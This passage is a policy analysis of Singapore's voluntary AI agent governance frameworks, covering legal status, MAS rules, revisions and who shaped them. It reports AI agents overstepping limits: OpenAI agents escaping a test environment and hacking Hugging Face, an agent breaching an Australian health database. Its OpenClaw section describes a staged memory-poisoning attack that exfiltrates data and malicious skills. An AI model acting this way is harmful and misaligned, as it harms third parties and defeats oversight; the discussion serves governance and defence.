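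IMDA does not explain why it left out reporting incidents to outside parties. It may have seen little point in telling companies to report incidents without specifying how serious an incident must be or who should receive the report. The AI Verify Foundation describes the 2024 framework as a first step towards more detailed guidelines on each of its nine dimensions, so a guideline on incident reporting would be a natural place to specify both.

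### Reading three frameworks together

The three documents run to almost 160 pages, including covers and acknowledgements. Reading them is probably less work for a company than translating between their terms and deciding which of the older advice still applies to its agent. A small firm could easily miss the 2020 advice on explaining decisions, because the 2024 framework describes the 2020 one as guidance for traditional AI.

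IMDA does not direct readers of Version 1.5 to a consolidated guide, and the list of further resources omits even the 2020 framework. The self-assessment guide that accompanied the 2020 framework predates both later documents.

A company can shorten its reading by starting with the agentic framework and choosing only the relevant parts of the older ones. If its agent makes decisions about customers or job applicants, it should also read PDPC's seven pages of advice on communicating with stakeholders. If it trains or adapts a model, it should also read the five pages on data. Every deployer should read the two-page 2024 discussion of incident reporting, then decide in advance whom it would tell if its agent harmed someone outside the company.

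## What it means for the framework to be voluntary

A company that deploys an AI agent in Singapore commits no offence by ignoring IMDA's framework. It doesn't have to assess risks the way IMDA recommends, register the agent or prove that it ran tests. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

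A travel agency whose AI booking agent leaked a customer's passport number would face no penalty for skipping IMDA's advice on limiting the agent's web access. But the Personal Data Protection Act requires the agency to protect the personal data it holds, its contract with the customer may require confidentiality, and the customer could sue for negligence if the agency's carelessness caused a loss. These duties apply whether or not the agency has heard of the framework, and following every recommendation would not excuse it from them.

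The framework could still matter in court. A judge deciding a negligence claim has to consider what a reasonable company would have done and could consult published guidance, though it would not settle the question. A large customer can also write IMDA's recommendations into its contract with a vendor, which makes them binding between the two companies.

In August 2026 the MP Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to companies whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) replied that these companies should have clear oversight roles, and controls that match the system's risks and autonomy. It did not say whether a company that fell short of this would be negligent.

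### Recommendations that read like requirements

IMDA says that organisations "should" or "could" take its measures, or should "consider" them. The executive summary, for example, says that organisations "could" use identity management to make an agent's actions traceable. Some readers treat such recommendations as obligations, as Kroehl (2026) does in *Trust Without Trusting* by writing that the framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity and an audit trail. IMDA recommends both but cannot penalise a company that has neither. The November debate on a registry showed that the government has not even decided whether Singapore needs shared infrastructure for identifying agents.

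It is easy to describe the voluntary framework as if it were mandatory. Bird & Bird explains that compliance is voluntary, but then says that organisations "must" give users enough information. At the January launch, MDDI itself said that organisations "need to put in place" the measures. A foreign company that relied on such summaries could easily conclude that Singapore had passed a law on agents.

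### Guidance, supervisory expectations and law

Singapore also has rules that fall between voluntary guidance and statute. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), for example, issues both guidelines and binding notices to the financial institutions it supervises. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains the difference using older MAS documents on outsourcing and technology risk:

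| Kind of rule | Example | If an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | IMDA's agentic framework | No direct penalty |
| Supervisory expectation | MAS guidelines | No offence or civil penalty, but MAS may judge the institution to be riskier and require it to fix the problem |
| Binding notice | MAS Notice on Technology Risk Management | A criminal offence |
| Statute | Personal Data Protection Act | The penalties set out in the Act |

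MAS issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS mainly expects institutions to assign clear accountability for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control risks from other companies' AI, and keep their measures in proportion to the risk.

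MAS's AI risk management guidelines are final but not yet in effect. Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems. They have another year to meet those on life cycle controls and capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

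Dayos and Bank of Singapore both appear in IMDA's case studies. Dayos automates its own IT tickets and answers to no supervisor for how it sorts them, whereas Bank of Singapore, whose agents draft memos on customers' wealth, will have to satisfy MAS that it manages the risks of those agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will be accountable for AI in their services even if another company developed or operates it. IMDA gives deployers similar advice about vendors, but MAS can follow up with the institutions it supervises.

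Other regulators have their own instruments. The Ministry of Health has updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare. In May 2026 the Cyber Security Agency planned to write to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. Few boards would treat a letter from their regulator as optional, and MDDI said this one would set out "clear expectations", including a review of their defences against AI-enabled threats.

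Some guidance also explains binding law. PDPC's 2024 advisory guidelines cover how the Personal Data Protection Act applies to the use of personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. A company can ignore the guidelines without penalty, but if it misreads the Act as a result, it may break the law.

### The harms that Singapore has legislated on

Ministers often point out that existing laws cover AI. These are the main ones they have named, along with a newer law on online safety:

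| Harm | Law | Specific to AI or synthetic content? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or loss of personal data | Personal Data Protection Act | No |
| Unfair treatment in employment | Workplace Fairness Act | No |
| Scams, including AI-enabled ones | Online Criminal Harms Act | No |
| Fake or altered content showing election candidates | Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Yes |
| Online abuse, including AI-enabled harassment | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | No |

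Of the five laws in the table, only the elections law deals specifically with digitally generated or manipulated content. Three mainly concern what people post or send to one another. None is specifically about software that takes actions, so if the shop's refund agent wrongly refuses 50 customers, the customers will probably have to rely on consumer law, contract or negligence.

### The argument for guidance

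Ministers' answers and official statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. AI agents change faster than Parliament can write laws for them.
2. Existing laws already cover most of the harm that agents can do.
3. Companies have their own reasons to follow good guidance.
4. The government can turn guidance into binding rules later if necessary.
5. For now, Singapore should therefore guide companies instead of passing a law on agents.

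The minister, Josephine Teo, argued in October 2025 that technology moves faster than legislation. Tham (2025), in *S’pore will take a proactive, practical and collaborative approach to agentic AI*, reports that she wanted to govern such technologies even before anyone could fully predict their implications. When an MP later asked about mandatory content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, MDDI replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured.

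IMDA's own framework is the best evidence for the premise. Version 1.0 listed eight risk factors in January, and by May IMDA's list included two new factors. If Parliament had written the original eight into law in January, the law would have lacked those two.

But Parliament could impose a simple duty, such as telling people when they are dealing with an agent, and let a regulator update the details instead of listing risk factors in the law. It could also legislate only where mistakes are most serious, an option the MP Sylvia Lim raised in May 2026 when she asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The elections law shows that Parliament can legislate on a fast-moving technology once it has identified a specific harm. So the premise supports keeping technical advice out of statute, but it doesn't rule out a few simple duties.

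In July 2026 the MP Alex Yeo asked which risks would justify regulation, and MDDI (2026) answered that existing legislation already addressed many AI risks. This is plausible for familiar wrongs. Fraud is illegal whether a person or an AI agent writes the message, and an employer cannot excuse discrimination by blaming its software.

The main objection is that a law against a harm does not help a victim who cannot show who caused it. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap", and the travel agency's customer would face it. Another problem is that in October 2025 the ministry listed the Workplace Fairness Act among the laws that covered AI risks (MDDI, 2025), but nine months later it still described the Act as "upcoming".

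Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as hiring. The ministry did not commit to this, and cited the Workplace Fairness Act as an example of existing protection. A human reviewer might notice that an agent rejected an applicant because of age or sex, or because it misread an unusual career path. The Act should help the first applicant but probably not the second.

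The first two premises are also in tension. If agents are changing too quickly for Parliament to understand, it is hard to be confident that older laws deal with them. In July 2026, Teo said the errors and risks of agentic AI were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). This uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed rules yet, but also a reason to doubt that the existing rules are enough.

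**Companies have their own reasons to comply.** Wang's argument for putting the deployer in charge relies on a similar idea, that the deployer bears the consequences of an agent's mistakes. Zia Hayat, the head of the identity company Callsign, gave another reason when IMDA published the second edition of the 2020 framework, calling it "an additional reassurance for customers". Some companies also restrict their agents without any legal duty specific to agents. Dayos does not let its agent make security changes, and MSD will not enable its more autonomous agents until it has software to enforce its policies.

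However, companies do not bear all the losses they cause. Suppose better safeguards for the refund agent would cost the shop S$30,000 a year and prevent S$100,000 in losses, of which S$20,000 would fall on the shop and S$80,000 on its customers. The safeguards are worthwhile overall, but buying them would leave the shop S$10,000 worse off. If customers could recover half their losses from the shop, the safeguards would save it S$60,000, twice what they cost. The third premise therefore depends on the second, because companies have much more reason to be careful when the law makes them pay for the harm they cause.

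Interests may also diverge over disclosure. Lim asked how the ministry would ensure accountability for agents that deal with the public when no explicit rule requires companies to disclose them. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework's advice to tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent. A company that expects to lose sales by disclosing its AI sales agent has a reason to ignore that advice. Teo has also announced a study of "nutrition labels" for AI applications, which Conventus Law compares to the labels on food and medicine, but the study does not oblige anyone to use them.

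Guidance can become binding later. In its July reply, MDDI said that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for future policies. The best example is finance, where MAS consulted on its AI guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. In March it published a handbook developed with a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, and in October it issued the final guidelines.

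This example has limits. The deadline for meeting the last of the expectations falls almost three years after the consultation began, and even then they will be guidelines, not law. MAS also already supervised the companies concerned, whereas a shop or a recruitment software company has no equivalent supervisor for its use of AI. The government would first have to decide who should enforce a rule for such companies.

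Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards. MDDI replied that it would work with sector regulators to monitor how agents were used, learn from other countries and adjust the framework as necessary, but it named no event, number or date that would lead to such standards. The general framework has been voluntary since January 2019, so although binding rules may come later, there is little indication of when.

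A certain number of serious incidents in one sector might be a useful trigger for making the guidance mandatory. But IMDA's framework does not ask companies to report incidents to anyone outside the company, so the government might never receive evidence that voluntary guidance had failed.

Together, the premises make a good case for leaving technical methods to guidance. Nobody yet knows the best way to delegate permissions between agents or score their reasoning, and a law could lock in a poor method. The case is much weaker for disclosure and incident reporting, where the duty is simple and a company may gain by staying silent.

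### How many companies follow the frameworks

In January 2020, IMDA announced in the press release *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) that 15 global companies had "taken up" the framework. The government also used 15 organisations as examples, eight in the second edition and eight in the accompanying compendium, with MSD in both. One of the 15 was a polytechnic. The figure is therefore a count of the government's partners, not an estimate of how many companies in Singapore used the framework.

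Fourteen of the 15 also supplied statements, which vary in what they claim:

| What the statement describes | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of the framework in the organisation's own work | 6 | Callsign, DBS, Mastercard, Ngee Ann Polytechnic, Omada Health, UCARE.AI |
| Existing practices or tools that align with the framework | 4 | CUJO AI, pymetrics, Suade Labs, Symphony AyasdiAI |
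| General support | 4 | Facebook, Grab, MSD, Visa |

CUJO AI and Suade Labs both called the framework "thorough and very useful in approaching difficult ethical AI governance issues", and Omada Health used much the same words. The three companies probably worked from a shared draft, so their praise is weak evidence of what each thought. The release has no statement from HSBC, the fifteenth organisation.

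The figures for the agentic framework, such as the number of companies that gave feedback on Version 1.0, also measure participation rather than adoption. A company may comment on a recommendation because it plans to follow it or because it hopes IMDA will drop it. Calculating an adoption rate would also require knowing how many companies in Singapore deploy agents.

Adoption would not show that the guidance works, either. Ngee Ann Polytechnic comes closest to claiming a result, crediting the 2020 framework with helping to make its admissions assistant "reliable and effective" and citing positive feedback from applicants and lecturers. But it gave no comparison with an assistant built without the framework.

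Comparing companies that adopted the framework with those that did not could also mislead, because careful companies may be more willing to adopt guidance and may have had fewer incidents without it. Callsign, for example, said it had developed its own governance processes before it reviewed the framework. A better study would follow companies before and after they changed their practices and compare them with similar companies that did not, using reliable records of failures from both groups. None of the evidence from 2020 or 2026 described here does this, so it cannot show whether the frameworks have prevented any harm.

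The new MAS guidelines could make such a study easier. Financial institutions will have to meet the first set of expectations by October 2027, and MAS can ask them for information. Researchers could compare incidents before and after that date, though some institutions will start early and AI systems will change a good deal in the meantime.

### The statements of October 2026

In early October 2026, MPs asked whether Singapore's digital systems could withstand AI agents, after an OpenAI agent had hacked into a national healthcare database in Australia. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Elysia Tan, 2026) calls the breach the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Teo gave written answers on 6 October, and Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, took further questions the next day.

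Teo said no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. This is only partly reassuring, because an organisation may not realise that an agent was behind an intrusion. She called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is considering stronger protection as AI systems become more autonomous.

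Tan Kiat How acknowledged that agents create new dimensions of risk but said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to them. He also said that:

- government agencies are running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly;
- private companies should take appropriate care when they deploy agents;
- sector regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, some voluntary and some not;
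- existing regulation includes frameworks for reporting incidents.

The last point is a partial answer to the criticism that IMDA left incident reporting out of its framework. Existing rules may cover a serious leak of personal data or an attack on critical infrastructure, but they are less likely to cover near misses.

Much of this repeated what MDDI had told the MP Andre Low in October 2025, which was that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents, that trials were under way and that it was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems". Tan Kiat How used the same words a year later. In 2025, the review may have meant work on the agentic framework, which IMDA published three months later. By October 2026, IMDA had published two versions of the framework, and the ministry did not explain what the new review would add to them.

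The study of stronger safeguards for high-risk uses may matter more, since it suggests that the government sees a possible gap. But as reported, the ministers did not promise a bill, give a timetable, define a high-risk use or say whether the stronger safeguards would be binding. Low had asked a year earlier for a specific plan to regulate agents, including any new legal powers, and the October statements did not include one.

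### How the European Union's approach differs

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on the companies it covers. Kroehl notes that its articles on human oversight and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity apply to agents in high-risk domains. IMDA covers the same subjects, including checkpoints, testing and security, but its framework is advice that companies can decline.

The EU AI Act also defines high-risk categories in law, while IMDA's framework lets each deployer assess its own agent's risk. The European approach gives companies less room to underestimate their risks, but a legal category may fit an unusual agent badly and take years to amend. IMDA's framework also has no equivalent to the Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents.

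Singapore's financial sector is moving somewhat closer to the European model. Conventus Law described MAS's draft guidelines as generally less prescriptive than the AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work. Outside finance, the difference remains large. A Singapore company that sells a recruitment agent to European employers has to check its duties under the Act, while one that sells the same agent only in Singapore can decide how much of IMDA's advice to follow.

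## How the frameworks are revised

Iterative governance means publishing guidance early and changing it as people gain experience with the technology. PDPC described its 2020 framework as "living and voluntary", and IMDA calls the agentic framework a "living document". Singapore's agencies have issued new editions, written separate documents for new technologies, and turned advice into firmer forms, such as tests or standards.

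| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | First general framework, based on the 2018 discussion paper | Starting point |
| January 2020 | Second edition | New edition |
| 2022 | AI Verify testing framework and toolkit | Firmer form |
| May 2024 | Generative AI framework, four months after a draft | New document |
| January 2026 | Agentic framework, Version 1.0 | New document |
| January 2026 | Starter kit for testing language model applications | Firmer form |
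| May 2026 | Version 1.5, updated in June | New edition |
| October 2026 | Starter kit for testing agents | New document and firmer form |
| October 2026 | First accredited testing firms | Firmer form |
| Unfinished | Proposed international standard on benchmarking and red teaming | Firmer form |

A new edition can correct a mistake in the earlier text, but a separate document leaves that text unchanged. So far, the term "living" has applied mostly to the newest document. The 2020 framework has had no new edition for almost seven years, although IMDA still names it as the foundation for the agentic one. Osmond and Jego's objection to the phrase "full control", for example, could lead to a correction only if someone revised the 2020 text.

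Nearly all the steps towards a firmer form concern testing. The October 2026 guidelines from MAS, the financial regulator, belong to a separate line of work. PDPC noted in 2020 that MAS had published its own principles for AI in finance in November 2018, two months before PDPC's first edition.

News coverage can also make guidance seem firmer than it is. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026), a summary from a regulatory news service, interprets one of IMDA's case studies as a sign of "emerging regulatory expectations", but IMDA presented the measures in that case study as practices that users "can consider adopting".

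Frequent revision makes it harder to turn guidance into a standard, because testers need a fixed text to test against. Chee reports that the October testing kit will also change in response to feedback and new practices, so two companies using it a year apart could run different tests. The version number doesn't always identify the text, because IMDA kept the number 1.5 for its June update. A contract that refers to the framework should therefore give the date as well.

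### The 2020 and 2026 revisions compared

| | First to second edition | Version 1.0 to Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between them | 363 days | 118 days |
| Sources of feedback | Organisations that had adopted AI, and expert groups of the European Commission and the OECD | More than 60 companies |
| Structure | Four areas, two of them renamed | The same four dimensions |
| Examples | Industry examples in each section, and a separate compendium | 14 case studies, then a fifteenth in June |
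| Tools published alongside | Self-assessment guide | None |
| Advice removed or narrowed | Limits on when to audit an algorithm | None listed |

Both revisions left the structure almost unchanged and added examples and detail. The agentic framework grew much faster, from 27 to 51 numbered pages in four months. Case studies account for about 15 of the 24 added pages. IMDA also lists nine main changes to the guidance itself. Seven are additions, one updates the material on protocols, and one refines the diagram of the companies involved in supplying an agent.

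PDPC narrowed its guidance more in 2020. The clearest example is algorithm audits, in which an outsider examines how a model works. In the second edition, PDPC specified that such an audit should take place only if it is necessary to discover how the algorithms operate, and only when a regulator requests it as part of a forensic investigation. PDPC also clarified that the framework did not address every ethical principle in its annex. A company could therefore find fewer things to do in the second edition than in the first, whereas Version 1.5 is unlikely to shorten a company's list.

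PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) announced the new edition together with a self-assessment guide, which companies could use to compare their practices with the new text. Version 1.5 instead comes with a one-page list of changes, which shows companies what is new but doesn't help them find gaps in their own practices.

A four-month cycle suits a fast-moving technology, but it leaves little time to find out whether the advice works. A company that started a three-month trial the day IMDA released Version 1.0 would have finished in late April, less than a month before Version 1.5 came out. Much of the feedback probably reflects what companies thought of the text or were already doing, more than what happened when they followed it. GovTech, for instance, started the rollout in its case study in October 2025, before the framework existed.

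Readers also need time to catch up with each revision. *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) summarized Version 1.5 ten weeks after its release. If the next revision also took four months, more than half of that time would already have passed.

IMDA's request for feedback also encourages additions to the framework. IMDA suggests five questions for readers, and three are about what else the framework should include (other risks, other dimensions, and further challenges and best practices). Another is about whether the four dimensions are practical, which invites criticism. IMDA does not ask which recommendations a company tried and abandoned, or which it would delete.

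### OpenClaw: applying the framework to a new product

IMDA can respond to new technology without revising the whole framework by publishing a case study of a single product. Its *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, applies the framework's four dimensions to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people control through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and its use grew very quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA's references include security guidance on OpenClaw that the Chinese authorities published in March.

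OpenClaw was a demanding test for the framework because its default settings are permissive. It can open any file that the person who installed it can open, including those where it stores passwords and access keys. It may take instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. Users can extend it with "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, many of which come from strangers. A security company found 341 malicious skills on one public marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high in severity and more than ten rated critical.

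IMDA also describes an attack in stages. An attacker first gets OpenClaw to remember to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Later, the attacker adds a second instruction, to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable, but when the user next asks for a financial report, OpenClaw follows both and sends the data out. Restarting the software doesn't help because the instructions are in its long-term memory.

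| Dimension | Problem with OpenClaw | IMDA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound risks | It inherits the user's access to files | Run it on a separate device or cloud system, from an account with few privileges |
| Make humans accountable | It can take irreversible actions | Let it automate low-risk work, but require approval before it pays, deletes critical data or writes to outsiders for the organisation |
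| Technical controls | It stores the credentials it uses, and restarting the computer erases its default logs | Give it placeholder credentials that a separate service replaces with real ones, and save the logs elsewhere |
| End-user responsibility | Careless employees may misuse it | Train them in what it may access and do |

The four dimensions cover OpenClaw's main risks, but unevenly. Of the 27 recommendations in the case study, 18 fall under technical controls and only one under end-user responsibility. The advice on accountability covers approvals and levels of autonomy, but not how to divide responsibility between teams and companies, which takes up much of the framework. The omission makes sense for a personal assistant, since the same person may install, use and supervise it. There may also be no vendor to sign a contract with, so IMDA suggests checking who publishes a skill and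 whether its code is open to inspection.

IMDA acknowledges that OpenClaw is useful because it has broad access and can act independently, and that each restriction makes it less useful. It wants people to accept the resulting risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a default setting. It calls the study a starting point, not a complete solution.

Some of IMDA's advice in the OpenClaw study would help with almost any agent. For example, IMDA says the off switch should be somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent that can disable it is not contained. It also recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a clean copy and checking its memory and any connected systems. Version 1.5, which came out six days later, omits both points from its general recommendations and from its summary of the study, so a company that doesn't use OpenClaw could easily miss them.

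The case study is also guidance rather than a deployment report. IMDA drew on the experience of two government agencies and five companies (Grab, Microsoft, Tencent, AIDX and Stability Solutions) that had experimented with OpenClaw. The case study does not describe what any of them tried or whether the safeguards worked.

### Who contributes to the text

Version 1.5 ends with a list of the organisations that gave feedback or shared their experience. There are 62 names under "Industry" and eight government agencies. IMDA does not sort the industry names any further. Grouping them by main business gives an approximate picture, though some companies both use agents and sell technology:

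| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of AI, software, security or testing | 19 | Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Resaro |
| Consultancies and IT service firms | 11 | Ernst & Young, PwC, NCS |
| Companies that mainly use AI in another business | 10 | DBS, MSD, the energy company SP Group |
| Research, professional and trade bodies | 4 | Gradient Institute, Singapore Computer Society |
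| International public bodies | 1 | Interpol |
| Unclear from the name | 17 | Aethryx, Vaara |
| Singapore government agencies | 8 | CSA, GovTech, MAS |

At least 30 of the 62 therefore sell technology or advice, three times as many as mainly use technology. The true number is probably higher, since several of the unclear names look like AI start-ups. No name on the list is recognisable as a consumer group or trade union. The Competition and Consumer Commission, one of the eight agencies, may have partly represented consumers' interests.

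The framework's list of further reading leans the same way. It has 51 entries, three of which are repeats:

| Publisher | Entries |
|---|---|
| Technology vendors | 26 |
| Non-profit bodies, mostly concerned with security | 12 |
| Consultancies | 6 |
| Singapore government agencies | 5 |
| A university and a business magazine | 2 |

All six entries on testing and monitoring come from vendors: two from Microsoft and one each from Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and LangChain. These companies know a great deal about testing agents, but they also sell agents or the tools to build and test them, so the entries don't provide an independent view of how well such tests work.

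Vendors may shape the framework's advice to suit their products, even without bad faith. A vendor will naturally recommend the kind of control it knows how to build, and is less likely to suggest that a customer use ordinary software instead of an agent. Vendors also have little reason to propose duties for themselves. It suits the industry that the framework gives model developers no specific duties and does not ask companies to report incidents to outside bodies.

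That doesn't prove that companies influenced either choice. A guide for deployers would say little about developers anyway, and some of the changes in Version 1.5 are unwelcome to vendors, such as treating reliance on an outside provider as a risk factor. Version 1.5 does not show which organisation asked for which change, or which suggestions IMDA rejected. A short table of comments and responses would let readers judge the companies' influence.

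The main argument for involving firms closely is that those that build and run agents have the practical knowledge of them. An official would have struggled to guess that Cyber Sierra's questionnaire agent would make mistakes by consulting expired documents. Officials also need help to keep up. When IMDA and Microsoft announced a partnership on AI safety in June 2026, they argued that AI was moving faster than any one organisation could manage, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Microsoft had also contributed to Version 1.5 and the OpenClaw study, and it published four of the 51 entries in the reading list.

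This is a good reason to consult companies, but it doesn't justify consulting so few other groups. A recruitment company knows how its agent ranks applicants, but it may never hear from the applicants its customers wrongly rejected, who could describe mistakes that don't appear in its logs. IMDA could invite consumer and worker groups to comment without losing the technical advice it gets from vendors.

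### Learning or accumulation

A framework can grow longer without anyone having learned much from using it. Evidence of learning would include advice the agency withdrew because it didn't work, changes it made in response to failures, and measurements of what the safeguards achieved.

IMDA does not report withdrawing any recommendations in Version 1.5. It lists only the main changes, so it may have made small deletions without mentioning them. Four months is also a short time to discover that a recommendation is wrong. PDPC's narrower advice on algorithm audits is closer to a withdrawal, although PDPC called it a clarification and didn't attribute it to a failed audit.

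The case studies include some failures. Google and the government found several faults when they tested computer-use agents, and Cyber Sierra discovered its problem with expired documents early in development. GovTech had what IMDA calls "teething issues" during its rollout, such as problems with network settings. Cyber Sierra and GovTech changed their approach as a result. None of the 15 case studies reports an agent in regular use that harmed a customer, leaked data or took an action it had no permission to take. X0PA names mistakes its recruitment agents can make but does not say how often they have made them. The OpenClaw study contains the most evidence of problems, mainly from security researchers rather than organisations that deployed the product.

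The companies probably had some failures, but they volunteered their own cases. At least six of them (Dayos, Tencent, X0PA, Cyber Sierra, Terminal 3 and Workday) described agents built on technology they also sell, which gave them a strong reason to choose successes.

The measurements are similarly biased towards savings of money and time. Dayos reports lower licensing costs, and Cyber Sierra reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. IMDA includes no figures for how many harmful actions a safeguard prevented or missed.

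IMDA could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. It could ask each company in the case studies to report after a year how many agent actions its staff had to reverse before and after it introduced a control. It could also accept anonymous accounts of failures, since companies may be willing to describe a leak if their customers won't recognise them.

The next version will be a better test of whether IMDA learns from failures, because more evidence of them has become public since May. Chee reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to complete a task. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own agents had also hacked other organisations. IMDA recommends isolated environments in Version 1.5, but after these incidents a deployer may wonder how to tell whether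 the isolation works. IMDA had already warned in the OpenClaw study that a system may not enforce its network restrictions, and advised testers to attempt forbidden actions. If IMDA moved that advice into the main text, explained which incident prompted the change and removed something less useful, that would be good evidence of learning.
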